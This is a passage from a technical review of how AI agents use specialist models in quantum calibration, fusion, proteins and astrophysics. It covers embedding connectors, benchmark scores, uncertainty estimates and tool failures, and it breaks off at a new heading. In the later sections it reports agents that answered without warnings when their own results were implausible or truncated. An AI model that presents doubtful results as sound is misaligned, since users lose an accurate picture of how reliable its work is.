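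Even for a processor with a million qubits, the case depends more on cost than on speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that having a language model make every decision would take 43.2 million calls a day, or 500 a second. At 0.3 seconds each, about 150 calls would be running at any moment, which is feasible but expensive. They project that QMClaw would need 432,000 calls a day at first, and fewer as it gained rules. No such processor exists, so these figures depend on an assumption about how often unexpected problems would occur.

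Rules also produce the same answer every time, and an engineer can trace each action to the rule that caused it. But fixed scripts fail when a signal looks different from what their writers expected. This weakness led Xu and colleagues to use a language model.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether simple statistics can predict the next calibration step, using data on 73 qubits and 2,476 steps from a real device. A method based on the previous two steps and the quality of their results was right 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a language model. The team says the language-model result needs more samples, so the small difference doesn't establish which is better. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the step taken in the original session, even if a different step would have been wiser.

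In a live demonstration, a user sent QMClaw a request through the messaging app WeChat, and the system calibrated one superconducting qubit and returned the results of each step. QMClaw used measurement and curve-fitting tools, not a learned model of the qubit. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested QMClaw on only one type of device and have not compared it with established calibration software such as Qiskit Experiments.

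## Numbers, plots and embeddings as channels between models

The agents that calibrate quantum processors receive fitted values, error messages and pass-or-fail results, and Livermore's design agent reads plots. None receives an embedding from a specialist model. Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026) argue in *AI Mindmeld* that translating everything into text or pictures creates a severe bottleneck, and they instead write embeddings directly into a language model. Whether this helps depends on what information the translation leaves out and whether the language model can use that information.

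### What a summary can lose

A theorem from information theory supports the bottleneck argument. Let Y be something unknown, such as what a plasma will do next. Let Z be a specialist's embedding, and let T be a text summary that a program computes from Z. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y. Since T has no access to Y except through Z,

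I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;Z)

The two sides are equal only if T already contains everything in Z that bears on Y.

Suppose an embedding encodes which of four equally likely things a plasma will do: stay calm, fluctuate harmlessly, drift into the wall or disrupt. This is two bits of information. A summary that gives only "safe" for the first two outcomes and "unsafe" for the others has one bit. That is enough for a physicist who only wants to know whether to run the experiment, but an engineer who wants to prevent the problem needs the second bit, because a drift and a disruption call for different responses.

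Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Scientific Foundation Model Collaboration*, apply the same inequality to scientific data that someone writes out as text for a language model. They also calculate the cost in accuracy. If X is the original data and T(X) is the text, the lowest achievable mean squared error rises by

E‖E[Y|X] − E[Y|T(X)]‖²

This is the average squared distance between the best guess from the data and the best guess from the text. For example, suppose a temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4 kiloelectronvolts. The data give its exact value, but the text indicates only whether it is above 3. The best guesses from the text are 2.5 and 3.5, which are typically off by about 0.29 kiloelectronvolts.

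The inequality applies to every processing step, not just conversion to text. IGNITE drops the phase of its signals before it computes an embedding, and no later channel can restore it. Text can also be nearly lossless. A program could write out all 256 numbers of an IGNITE embedding to six decimal places, but a general model would be unable to interpret them. The inequality limits how much information reaches the receiving model but doesn't determine how much of it the model can use.

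A single number can be enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If p is the probability that the answer Y is "yes" given the embedding Z, then I(Y;p) = I(Y;Z), so p contains all the information in the embedding about the answer. PACMAN's tearing controller needs only a probability to compare with its thresholds, and a decoder for one protected qubit needs to return only one bit. A specialist's estimate of p may be wrong, but sending the whole embedding would not necessarily correct it.

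A single number is not enough if nobody knew the question when they built the tool, or if the answer depends on two specialists together. Suppose one specialist's embedding reveals a bit a, another's reveals a bit b, the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether they agree. Either specialist alone can only report a probability of one half, which is correct but useless. A general model that could read both embeddings would know the answer.

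Li and colleagues' own system, Eywa, sends no embeddings to the language model. Through the Model Context Protocol, a *query compiler* turns the language model's interpretation of the task into a structured request, and a *response adapter* turns the specialist's output into something the language model can read. The response adapter is subject to the same inequality as any other summary. The team proves that Eywa outperforms a language model alone, but this result is not very surprising because the proof assumes that the specialist outperforms every language-only model on its data and that the interface does not make the specialist's results worse.

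The experiments are better evidence. When GPT-5 nano, a small model, worked with two specialists, one for time series and one for tables, the average score rose from 0.615 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, and token use fell by 30 percent. An agent can therefore benefit from a specialist through ordinary structured output. Li and colleagues did not test how much more it would gain from an embedding.

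### Plots of quantum calibration experiments

A plot contains more information than a single number, and people can still read it. When engineers look for the pulse strength that flips a qubit, a plot shows whether the share of 1s follows a wave, whether the measurements cover a full cycle, and whether the fitted curve matches the points. Curve fitting assumes a particular formula and can fail without reporting an error when the formula is wrong. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained on many kinds of failure could catch such cases.

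The benchmark has 243 samples from 22 families of experiments, mostly on superconducting qubits and neutral atoms. Simulations produced 186 samples and real hardware 57. A model receives a plot and some background on the experiment, and answers six questions. It describes the plot, classifies the outcome, explains its scientific significance, judges any fitted curve, extracts physical parameters and gives a diagnosis such as "success" or "no signal".

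The team tested 18 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model when given no examples, averaged 72.3 out of 100. Ising Calibration 1, which NVIDIA fine-tuned from an open Qwen model for this task, averaged 74.7. The table gives four of the six scores, plus the diagnosis score after the model had seen labelled plots from the same family of experiments. It also includes Ising Calibration 1.5, which NVIDIA released in July 2026.

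| Model | Description | Outcome | Fit | Diagnosis | Diagnosis with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 57.2 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 49.0 | 76.1 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 54.3 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Ising Calibration 1 | 87.8 | 67.1 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 42.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 86.2 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 76.5 | 86.9 |

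All six models describe plots much better than they classify outcomes. The description scores are weaker evidence than the others because two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the descriptions, while ordinary code scored the outcomes, fits and diagnoses.

Across all models, 60.7 percent of experiments with poorly chosen settings received the label "expected behavior". Of the wrong diagnoses, 85 percent predicted success for an experiment that had failed. An agent that makes this mistake saves a bad setting and goes on to the next measurement, which may then fail for reasons that are hard to trace.

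Labelled examples helped the closed models a great deal, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining 28.9 points on diagnosis. But the examples included one plot for each possible diagnosis, which makes the task closer to matching. A laboratory with good records can provide such examples for familiar faults but not for one it has never recorded.

Several open models did worse when given examples. Qwen3.5-9B lost 18.4 points on diagnosis, and in a separate test the Qwen models did best with one example and declined as the number grew. Ising Calibration 1 is built on a Qwen model and inherited this weakness. Its diagnosis score fell from 75.3 to 42.4 with the same examples that raised Gemini's to 89.8.

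For version 1.5, NVIDIA switched to Google's Gemma 4 as the base. NVIDIA advertises the new version as 86.68 percent better than its predecessor when given examples, but most of this improvement came with the new base. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the model, *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B BF16*, the fine-tuned model and the original Gemma both average 81.2 with examples. Fine-tuning raised the score for extracting parameters from 76.9 to 85.0 but lowered the score for scientific analysis from 80.6 to 71.7. Without examples, fine-tuning raised the average from 68.8 to 74.5, which is no higher than version 1's average.

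Developers have replaced the closed models in the table since Cao and colleagues tested them. NVIDIA says version 1.5 is competitive with the leading closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its announcement gives no scores for either. The 72.3 score is from early 2026, so a laboratory choosing a model now should run the benchmark on current models.

Cao and colleagues also didn't give the models the numbers behind the plots, so their results can't show how much information is lost by using plots, or whether a general model would do better by analysing the data with code. In its technical description, NVIDIA notes that the benchmark uses selected plots instead of raw sensor data, and advises experts to check the model's output before acting on it.

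### Writing an embedding into a language model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that later tokens can draw on. Golkar and colleagues' method, the Latent Interconnect Protocol, changes this state for one token, a placeholder called a slot. The slot follows ordinary text in the prompt, such as "Tell me about the protein". A small trained mapping, called a *connector*, writes the specialist model's embedding into the slot's state at six of the layers.

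The connector first puts the embedding e on a standard scale by subtracting the average μ of each number and dividing by its usual spread s. For each chosen layer ℓ, it then multiplies the result by a trained matrix W and adds a trained vector b:

z = (e − μ)/s,  δ_ℓ = W_ℓ z + b_ℓ

The last step mixes δ_ℓ with the state h_ℓ that the slot already has:

u_ℓ = (1 − α_ℓ) h_ℓ/‖h_ℓ‖ + α_ℓ δ_ℓ/‖δ_ℓ‖,  h_ℓ ← ‖h_ℓ‖ u_ℓ/‖u_ℓ‖

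The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula mixes the directions of the state h and the message δ, and keeps the state's original length. If α is 0, the state doesn't change, and if α is 1, it points entirely in the direction of δ. For example, if h = (3, 0), δ = (0, 5) and α = 0.5, the mixture u is (0.5, 0.5), and stretching it to length 3 gives about (2.1, 2.1). The length of δ doesn't affect the result. Keeping the original length presumably avoids a state far larger or smaller than the later layers usually receive.

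Golkar and colleagues connected three protein specialists and three specialists for small molecules to three language models: two sizes of Gemma 3, and Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. They trained each connector separately, in three stages:

1. **Align.** The language model reads a description of a protein followed by its name, and the team records the internal states at the name. A regression then finds the mapping that best turns the specialist's embeddings into those states.
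2. **Select.** The team tries the mapping at one layer at a time on five yes-or-no questions, and picks six layers that work well and are spread through the model.
3. **Train.** The connector goes through 2,000 rounds of training on descriptions, yes-or-no questions and comparisons. Only the connector changes.

The language model and the specialist stay *frozen*, meaning their parameters do not change. Adding a specialist therefore doesn't affect the ones already connected, and the language model works as before on prompts without a slot. Training one connector took about three hours on a single processor for the smallest Gemma and 12 hours on eight processors for Kimi.

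This takes little compute compared with training a language model, but a connector works with only one pair of models. If a laboratory updates either model, it has to fit the connector again. Fitting a connector also requires access to the language model's internal states, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't offer to outside users.

### What the connectors can answer

The team scores yes-or-no questions with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives "yes" a higher score for a randomly chosen protein whose right answer is yes than for one whose right answer is no. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, if two DNA-binding proteins score 0.9 and 0.4 and two that don't bind DNA score 0.6 and 0.2, the DNA-binding protein scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so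 the AUROC is 0.75.

A high AUROC doesn't mean the answers are right. A model that answered yes for every protein could still have an AUROC of 1, as long as it was always a little more confident when yes was the right answer. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the ranking into answers.

The table gives results for Kimi on proteins and molecules that were not in the connectors' training data. Each range covers three specialists.

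| Question | In training? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Protein function and location, average | Yes | 0.92–0.93 |
| Molecule classes, average | Yes | 0.87–0.93 |
| Is the molecule's mass above 329 daltons? | No | 0.89–0.93 |
| Is the molecule a drug? | No | 0.65–0.72 |
| Is the molecule a metabolite? | No | 0.45–0.57 |

The metabolite result is close to what guessing would give. Part of the problem may be the labels, since a molecule may lack the metabolite label only because the database has no entry for it. Training also narrowed what the molecule connectors could do. Their scores on most of the new questions were higher after the first stage, before they had trained on any questions, than at the end. The protein connectors improved on both kinds of question. They trained on about 184,000 proteins, compared with 34,000 molecules for the molecule connectors, and on a wider range of questions.

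Some of the new questions are useful only as tests of the channel, because an agent could answer them with one line of code. A molecule's mass follows from its formula, and a protein's length is the number of letters in its sequence.

A supervised probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to answer one question using a specialist model's embedding, without a language model. It shows how much usable information the embedding contains. Golkar and colleagues compared probes with a larger kind of connector, which uses four tokens and a small neural network. The connector did as well as the probes on the questions it was trained on, but on protein questions that were new to it, it averaged 0.88 and the probes averaged 0.96. The comparison favours the probes, because each had trained on the question it was answering.

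The probe is probably the better choice for a question that a laboratory asks every day. It is as accurate as the connector, takes far less compute to run, and returns a probability that any agent can read as text. The connector is more useful for a question that has no probe, and 0.88 is a good result without any training on the question.

Golkar and colleagues also tested questions that depend on two specialists, as in the example of the two bits. They gave the language model a protein and a compound in separate slots and asked whether the protein catalyses a reaction involving the compound. The test takes two real pairs and swaps their compounds to create two false pairs. It measures how often a real pair scores higher than a false pair that shares its protein or compound. A model that scored each protein and compound separately and added the scores would get exactly 0.5, so a higher result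 requires using the two together.

With the standard connectors, Kimi scored 0.57 for unfamiliar compounds and 0.59 for those in the connector's training data. With larger specialists and the four-token connectors, the scores were 0.75 and 0.80. No connector had been trained on questions about proteins and compounds together. The team changed the specialists and the connectors at the same time, so it isn't clear which change raised the scores.

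Combining several views of one protein worked less well. With all three protein specialists in the prompt, Kimi did better than with any one of them, but the smallest Gemma did worse than with any one. The combination also failed a stricter test that the team had set in advance, which required it to beat both the best single specialist and the best specialist repeated three times on at least two of three measures.

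### Proteins mistaken for names

With an embedding in the prompt, brief reasoning lowered the average AUROC for all three language models, although language models usually answer hard questions better if they reason in text first. The team limited the reasoning to 200 tokens and kept answers that reached the limit, which may explain some of the drop. But when Kimi got the protein's real name as text instead of an embedding, reasoning raised its score by 0.03.

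The reasoning suggests a cause, which is that the language models often treated the slot as if the user had typed a protein's name there. In one case Kimi wrote that the user was asking about "Biotin-16-XX", when the embedding was of a spider toxin. The first training stage may encourage this, because it fits the connector to the language model's states when it reads names. Once the model has written a wrong name in its reasoning, it can go on to recall facts about the wrong protein.

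Golkar and colleagues tested whether the connectors convey more than a protein's name, which a specialist could send as text. They had each language model guess a name from the embedding, then asked the same questions with the guessed name in place of the embedding. Scores fell for all three models. Some of the guesses were wrong, so the team also compared proteins that share the same name in the database. The language models still did better than chance at judging which proteins were longer and which groups of organisms they came from, even though the name could not help tell them apart. The embeddings therefore contain usable information that the name does not, even if reasoning in text tends to lose it.

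### Stellar spectra as input tokens

*Talking with the Latents* (Kamai, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2026) connects a specialist model for stellar spectra to language models with 1, 8 and 32 billion parameters. A small network turns the specialist's 2,048 numbers into eight tokens, which enter the language model at its input, along with the question. Golkar and colleagues found with proteins and molecules that inserting a specialist's output at deeper layers works better than inserting it only at the input. After training the small network, Kamai and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on questions and answers about some 32,000 stars, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written from catalogue values.

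The resulting models estimated a star's temperature with a median error of 23 to 30 kelvin. Gemini 3 Pro, which received the raw spectrum as numbers, a plot of it and a long guide to analysing spectra, had a median error of 358 kelvin. Kamai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since Gemini had no training on these data. Gemini also had no access to the specialist. The specialist's own estimates had a median error of 36 kelvin, so an agent that called it as a tool and copied its estimate would have done nearly as well as the connected models.

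The case for an embedding should be stronger on questions outside the training data. The team gave the models a star's radius and asked for its luminosity, which follows from the radius and the temperature:

L/L☉ = (R/R☉)² (T/T☉)⁴

where ☉ marks the Sun's values. The largest model had a median error of 2.5 times the Sun's luminosity. An agent could instead get the temperature from the specialist and put it into the formula. At 6,000 kelvin, an error of 36 kelvin changes the result by only about 2.4 percent. The sample probably includes giant stars, which can be hundreds of times as bright as the Sun, so the two errors are not directly comparable. Still, the team did not test this simpler method, and it seems likely to win.

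In another experiment, they changed the embedding directly. They used the difference between the average embeddings of giants and ordinary stars to shift a giant's embedding towards the ordinary stars. Before the shift, the model described the star as a red giant at 4,742 kelvin. Afterwards, it described an ordinary star at 6,672 kelvin, which is good evidence that the answer depends on the embedding. The numbers in the new description were reasonably consistent with each other, but the model wrongly took the star's high metal content as a sign of old age, when metal-rich stars tend to be younger.

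Swapping the specialist for another raised the 8-billion-parameter language model's temperature error from 26.5 kelvin to 162, even though the second specialist predicted stellar properties about as well as the first and also produced 2,048 numbers. The second embedding evidently contained the temperature, since the specialist's own predictor could recover it, but the language model recovered it much less accurately. The team suspects that the first embedding works better because most of its numbers are close to zero, but this is a guess because the two specialists also differ in other ways. A laboratory cannot tell from a specialist's accuracy alone whether its embedding will work with a connector.

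### Connectors for plasma and quantum data

Neither Golkar and colleagues nor Kamai and colleagues tested plasma or quantum data. The closest quantum example is RiverONE, a small model that Ma, Long and colleagues (2026) built to read calibration plots. An image encoder trained on such plots produces an embedding, which a small network converts into tokens for a language model. RiverONE has about 1.9 billion parameters and reaches at least 95 percent of the performance of Ising Calibration 1, which has 35 billion.

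Many models that read images pass an embedding of the image into a language model, so the technique is routine for pictures. Ma and colleagues still encode a plot, so the embedding can't contain anything the plot leaves out. A connector for native quantum data would have to start from a decoder's embedding of the syndrome, or from a specialist model trained on raw measurement records.

The protein method would need changes for fusion or quantum computing. Each protein specialist produces an embedding for every position in the chain, and the connector receives their average. Averaging over a tokamak discharge blurs the moment a disturbance begins. In a surface code, an average over the checks loses the pattern of errors, just as the summary "five percent of the checks changed" does. The protocol allows several tokens per object, so a plasma connector could use one for each stretch of time,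 but nobody knows how many it would need.

Training data would be another difficulty. The protein connectors were trained on 184,000 proteins with curated descriptions. IGNITE's dataset has about 8,600 discharges, paired with operators' logs, which are less uniform. The molecule connectors had four times as many examples and still did worse on most new questions. Quantum error correction may be the easier place to start, because simulated syndromes are plentiful and the simulation records which errors it introduced. However, a connector would not help during a computation, because a language model is too slow.

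### Richness and readability

Text has practical advantages that the information inequality doesn't account for. If a tool returns "tearing probability 0.3 at 2.5 seconds", a physicist can see which quantity it predicted and for what time, compare it with a simulation, and find it in the log a year later. If a program inserts the embedding of the wrong discharge into a slot, the prompt looks the same as it would with the right one. Any language model can read the text, whereas a connector has to be refitted for each new model. If the specialist model was wrong, an unreadable channel also makes it harder to find out why.

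An embedding has the advantage when nobody knows which number to ask for. If the physicist asks whether anything about yesterday's discharge was unusual, an agent with ten tools gets ten answers, each about a quantity someone chose in advance. With a good connector, the language model might detect a combination that none of the tools covers. The results on proteins make this plausible, but Golkar and colleagues didn't compare their connectors with an agent that could call the same specialists repeatedly as tools. Such an agent can recover some of what a single summary loses by asking follow-up questions.

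Golkar and colleagues intend their protocol to work alongside tool calls, and one agent can use both. For the question about yesterday's discharge, an embedding could suggest where to look, and a tool call could then return a number that the physicist can check. Her original question was whether tomorrow's plasma will stay stable, and for that a well-tested disruption probability in plain text would be more useful than any embedding.

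## When the specialist's answer should be believed

Suppose a disruption predictor gives the physicist's planned discharge a 3 percent chance of disrupting, and her agent reports that the plan looks safe. This could have gone wrong in three places. Her plan may lie outside the predictor's validity range, so the 3 percent describes plasmas unlike hers. The predictor may have returned a warning with the number that was then dropped by the software between the two models. Or the general model may have received the warning and used the number anyway. Each fault needs a different repair, usually made by different people.

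### Validity range and calibrated confidence

The simplest validity range is a list of limits on the inputs. *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues, 2026) describes surrogates of SOLPS-ITER, a code that simulates the plasma near a tokamak's walls and often takes hours per run. The surrogates have five inputs, and the training runs cover a fixed range of each. The power flowing into the edge, for example, ranges from 2 to 16 megawatts, so a program can reject a request for 20 megawatts before calling the surrogate.

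Other limits are harder to enforce. All the training runs used one magnetic configuration of DIII-D, with deuterium as the only fuel. The surrogates have no input for plasma shape, so no check on the five inputs can catch a question about a differently shaped plasma. Someone has to write the limit into the tool's description, and the general model has to apply it.

A surrogate's training data can also have gaps inside the limits. SOLPS-ITER sometimes fails to reach a solution, more often in some kinds of plasma than in others. In an earlier set of 4,096 runs that Diaw and colleagues cite, about 29 percent failed. A surrogate trained only on the finished runs may learn little about the conditions that made the others fail, much as IGNITE learned little about disruptions. Diaw and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each simulation from the solution of the most similar finished run,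 and more than 95 percent of their runs then finished.

Calibrated confidence is a separate property. If a predictor gives 1,000 discharges a 3 percent chance of disruption and about 30 of them disrupt, its confidence is calibrated at that value. Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. If 3 percent of all discharges on a machine disrupt, a program that always answers "3 percent" is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between two plans. Calibration also holds only for cases like those in the test, so a predictor calibrated on last year's discharges can be badly overconfident after the laboratory replaces a sensor.

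### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

Many specialists return a single value without a probability. To estimate the uncertainty, developers often train several versions of the model, called an *ensemble*, and measure the spread of their predictions. If three networks predict temperatures of 95, 100 and 105 electronvolts, the standard deviation is 5. If they predict 60, 100 and 140, it is 40, and the average of 100 deserves less trust. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake, so a small spread does not guarantee an accurate prediction.

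The most careful test of this among the studies here comes from materials science, where researchers can calculate the right answer and compare it with the model's. An interatomic potential gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. Learned potentials stand in for slow quantum-mechanical calculations. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. The researchers built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, by resampling the training data, changing the network's starting values, switching off random parts of the network, or saving one network at different points in its training.

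On test arrangements similar to the training data, the average spread was roughly as large as the average error, so the team concludes that the spread is a reliable guide there. This holds for averages, but the spread was generally only weakly related to the error on individual arrangements. The relationship was strongest for the resampled ensemble, whose spread often understated its errors.

The team then stretched and compressed the crystals. For graphite and graphene close to their normal size, the predictions were good and the true energies fell within the predicted ranges. For diamond, most of the true energies fell outside the ranges. When the diamond crystal was stretched, its predicted energy levelled off, but the real energy rises.

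The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, but these came from simulations of crystals vibrating at ordinary and high temperatures. The atoms' surroundings in those simulations hardly overlapped with those in the stretching test. A tool description that said "trained on diamond" would have been true but would have falsely reassured an agent.

Further from the training data, the spread of the ensemble's predictions stopped growing and sometimes fell while the error continued to rise. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble, and a more modern network design was overconfident in the same way. Nobody has a full explanation. One idea was that the networks' last layer reaches its maximum output far from the training data, so all the members give similar answers. Kurniawan and colleagues found the last layer at its maximum in strongly compressed graphene, but also in normal graphene,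 where the predictions were good. Switching off more of the network widened the predicted ranges, but with 80 percent switched off, the network could no longer learn the task.

A large spread is therefore a good reason to doubt a prediction, but a small one is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the input lies within the validity range.

### A classifier for reliable predictions

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a small classifier, PROBE, to predict whether a potential's error is above or below a fixed limit, which is simpler than predicting the size of the error. PROBE uses the embeddings that the potential computes for each atom and leaves the potential unchanged. For AIMNet2, a potential for molecules, the limit was 1.64 kilocalories per mole, the median error in the training data.

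PROBE correctly judged whether a prediction was reliable for 71.6 percent of 3.76 million new molecules, compared with 57.6 percent for an ensemble of four networks. Calling every prediction reliable would have been right for 60 percent. The comparison slightly disadvantages the ensemble, because the team labelled predictions unreliable for the half of the molecules where the four networks' predictions had the largest spread, when only 40 percent were unreliable. The spread still contained some information, since a random split into halves would have scored 50 percent.

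PROBE is more useful if a laboratory can ignore its less confident verdicts.

| Minimum confidence | Molecules with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 71.6% |
| 0.7 | 54.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.9 | 23.9% | 93.2% |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 97.9% |

When PROBE gave a verdict only if its confidence was at least 0.9, the predictions it called reliable had an average error of 0.71 kilocalories per mole, compared with 10.22 for those it called unreliable. But it gave no verdict on more than three quarters of the molecules, and for those the laboratory would have to run the slow calculation or risk using an unchecked prediction. PROBE's confidence was well calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average. With a second potential, MACE-OFF23, it classified 80.5 percent of molecules correctly.

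"Reliable" here means better than the median, which may not be good enough for a particular purpose. The label also measures agreement with a quantum-mechanical approximation, not with experiment. The team expects PROBE to get worse for kinds of chemistry missing from the training data, but leaves a proper test of this to future work. PROBE labelled 82 percent of the molecules in a separate collection of 2.4 million reliable, but the collection has no reference energies, so nobody knows how many of these labels were right. PROBE improves on ensembles for molecules like those in its training data, but it is not known whether it avoids their failure on molecules far from that data.

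### Flags at the plasma's edge

Diaw and colleagues applied an ensemble of five networks to fusion. The networks predict the electron temperature and density at the outer edge of the plasma and at two targets in the divertor, the part of a tokamak that receives the heat and particles escaping from the plasma. The team uses the errors on validation data to rescale the spread of the five predictions. Roughly speaking, they flag a prediction if twice the spread exceeds the typical error.

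About 13 percent of the predictions for the inner target were flagged, compared with 3 percent for the outer one. This is because the plasma *detaches*, or cools before it reaches the target, more readily on the inner side. Near the point of detachment, a small change in the inputs can lead to a very different temperature. The surrogate's temperature predictions were also least accurate at the inner target, with an R² of about 0.89 compared with at least 0.94 elsewhere. So the flags point to the right region, and the team plans to run more simulations there.

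The test runs came from the same input ranges as the training runs, so they can't show whether the spread would grow outside those ranges. The paper reports how many predictions were flagged, but not how many of the large errors the flags caught. All five networks also learned from SOLPS-ITER, so they would agree on any mistake that the code makes. The comparison with measurements from DIII-D is still under way.

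A second surrogate from the same team allows another kind of check by predicting two-dimensional maps of temperature, density and flow from the five inputs. An optimiser can work backwards from a map to the inputs that would produce it, and the surrogate can then predict a new map from those inputs. A large difference between the two maps is a reason for doubt, but a close match is less conclusive because, as the team acknowledges, different inputs can lead to nearly the same plasma.

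### Warnings and units lost on the way

These flags help only if the general model receives them. Agents usually reach a tool through a *wrapper*, a small program that passes requests to the tool and returns its results. If a wrapper for the edge surrogate returned only the average of the five predictions, a flagged temperature would look the same as an unflagged one.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (September 2026), Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan looked for losses of this kind in ToolUniverse, a large collection of scientific tools for agents. Most of the tools they audited were biological databases rather than learned specialists. They counted a call as a *silent failure* if it seemed to succeed but returned a result that was incomplete or unclear for the task, with no warning to the agent or the user.

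A language model compared the documentation, website, programming interface and wrapper of each of 63 resources and proposed possible failures. An agent then received questions designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers checked 198 of these test cases by hand, covering 15 resources, and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the programming interface, 25 in the wrapper, and 11 in the resource itself or in the agent's interpretation. The researchers could not trace the other three to a source.

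The 91 failures are 46 percent of the test cases, but an agent in ordinary use would probably meet them less often, since every case targeted a suspected fault. Singh and colleagues also warn against reading the figure as a typical rate. The examples are more informative:

- Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returned values without their unit, although it uses two different ones.
- The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, dropped the fields that describe how complete and how contaminated a genome is.
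- AMPSphere's website shows the predicted probability that a peptide kills microbes, but its programming interface leaves this out.
- A search of EMDB, which has more than 61,000 entries, returned at most 1,000 of them.

The AMPSphere case comes closest to a specialist's confidence being lost before it reaches the agent. In another case, the agent received the number intact but misread it. ChIP-Atlas, a database of how proteins attach to DNA, gives a score of −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures how easily chance could explain a result. A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent took it for a count of 500.

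The agent usually told the user about explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated. Many of these faults are easy to fix. If a tool's output schema requires a unit, a validity flag and a measure of uncertainty, a wrapper that drops one of them causes a visible error.

Agents also write their own code to use a tool and produce an answer, and this code can introduce the same faults. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an astrophysics agent that used CAMB, a conventional simulation code that calculates the pattern of faint radiation left from the early universe. On 14 calculation tasks, with ten attempts at each, the agent scored 0.85 out of 1 when it could consult CAMB's documentation and 0.15 when it couldn't. The language model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current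 agents.

More importantly, nearly half the attempts without the documentation ran without an error but produced a wrong curve. Even with the documentation, the agent usually left out one setting in one of the tasks, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation didn't explain the convention behind that setting.

Rawat and Flek also gave the agent four research problems. In one, it estimated the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. Its five estimates differed by a factor of up to about 800, and three implied a physically implausible distribution of the matter, but the agent never warned that anything was wrong. In another, it reported how fast the universe is expanding from supernova data that cannot determine this without a separate measurement of distance, so the estimate only reflected the range of values the agent had allowed. The prompt had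 asked for this quantity, so the agent's mistake was to answer without a warning, although the paper describes it as a departure from the task. In both cases the reasons for doubt were in the agent's own results, and no software had dropped anything.

### What better judgement could gain

In a hypothetical example, a specialist tool answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a general model without the tool answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent.

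| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |
| **Tool wrong** | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |

An agent that always adopts the tool's answer is right on 56 + 24 = 80 percent of questions. An agent that always knew which of the two to believe would fail only when both are wrong, and would be right on 94 percent. Perfect judgement therefore adds 14 points here. The gain is smaller if the tool and the model tend to fail on the same questions, which seems likely when some plasmas are harder to predict than others.

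An agent relies too much on a tool only when it accepts answers that the available evidence should have made it doubt. This holds even if the agent adopts all 20 of the tool's wrong answers.

### An agent with a graph neural network

Of the experimental studies on acceptance, only *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) gave agents a learned predictor as a tool, and it did not deal with physics. The predictor was a graph neural network, which learns from items and the links between them. In the main experiment, the items were scientific papers, the links were citations, and the task was to sort each paper into one of 40 subjects. The researchers trained the network, froze it, and offered it to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes.

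An agent could get a prediction and a confidence level from a graph neural network (GNN). A separate call returned an anomaly score, described to the agent as "higher means the GNN is more likely ...", where a node is one paper. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could hardly use the tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as the GNN 60 percent of the time, the 3-billion model 97 percent, and the 7-billion model 98 percent. In 83 percent of cases, the largest model made only one call, taking the prediction without getting the anomaly score.

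The stronger models deferred more, but all of them were small and from one family, and almost all of the increase came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The instructions told the agent to consult its tools before answering, which explains why it called the network but not why it nearly always adopted the answer. In a second experiment, with Wikipedia articles about computer science, agreement was 96 to 100 percent.

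Wang and Vemuri measured how much accuracy the agent lost by deferring, using a perfect selector for comparison. For papers that mostly cite or are cited by papers on the same subject, the agent with 7 billion parameters was right 71 percent of the time and the selector 93 percent. Part of the gap came from another version of the agent, which could look up the subjects of linked papers and was right 81 percent of the time. The agent with the neural network couldn't choose this option because it didn't have the lookup tool, although Wang and Vemuri describe it as a better option that the agent left unused.

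The agent's real alternative was to read the paper's title and abstract and decide for itself, which gave the right answer for only 42 percent of the same papers. For the two groups of papers with more mixed links, the agent's own reading was right for 16 and 20 percent, compared with 30 and 44 percent for the network. Of these two options, deferring to the network was better overall. The agent's clearest fault was ignoring a warning score that it could have obtained with one more call.

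### Corrupted results from ordinary tools

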